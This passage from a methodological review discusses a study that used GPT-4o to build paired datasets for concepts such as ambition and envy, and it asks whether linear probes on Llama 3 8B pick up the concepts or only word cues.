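| Accuracy in four groups | Reliance on the cue that defines the groups | Reliance on other cues |

Checks on the embedding layer and on inserted words such as "very" or "indeed" complement these by testing how the model handles the words in a sentence.

### A method meant to keep the label from leaking

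Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, tried to prevent shortcuts in their datasets for four concepts (ambition, investigation, democracy and envy). They wanted texts that express a concept and texts that don't, with no other pattern that gives away the label.

The researchers first collected 30,000 short passages from old books to serve as templates. For each template, GPT-4o wrote one text that expresses the concept and one that doesn't, both following the template's sentence structure. It varied the setting, for example between sport, politics and music. GPT-4o then labeled every text again using a second prompt, which the researchers refined until the labels matched people's on more than 90% of at least 360 examples. They kept only the pairs whose two texts received opposite labels. The envy dataset has 15,350 texts.

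Matching the structure of the two texts in each pair should remove cues such as length and punctuation, at least when the model follows the template. The vocabulary can still differ. In one ambition pair, a character in one text says "I aim to reach a million followers this year", while a character in the other needs "the followers to see this", so the word "aim" could easily be a cue for ambition.

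Vocabulary appears to reveal much of the label. In Llama 3 8B, a probe on the average of all token embeddings detected ambition with 87% accuracy, compared with 92% for a probe on the last token in the final layer. Abdelwahab and colleagues compare the embedding result to a bag of words.

They argue that longer texts require more than this. Each of 50 stories had 32 sentences, only two of which expressed the concept. The last-token probe's output rose at those sentences and fell after them, while a running average over all tokens didn't show this pattern. But averaging over a long story would dilute a word cue as much as a concept, and the last-token probe may have responded to words in the two sentences.

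Shuffling the labels reduced accuracy to about 50% in every layer, which Abdelwahab and colleagues take as evidence that the probes weren't learning the concepts on their own. Probes limited to 40 weights still reached at least 75% accuracy for ambition in the three layers the researchers examined in Llama 3 8B. The second result is better evidence that the probes weren't overly flexible, but neither result shows whether they relied on vocabulary, since a probe needs very few weights to detect the word "aim".

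Abdelwahab and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the method. One model wrote every text with the same prompts, so the test texts resemble the training texts and accuracy may be lower on other writing. They checked only a sample of the pairs to see whether the model had followed the template, and they say that subtler patterns may still reveal the label. Students rather than linguists provided the human labels, and the correct label for some texts was a matter of opinion.

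The datasets are public, so researchers could train a bag-of-words classifier on the envy texts and collect the pairs it gets wrong. Once new raters have checked them, those pairs would be a good start for a test set in which vocabulary no longer predicts envy.
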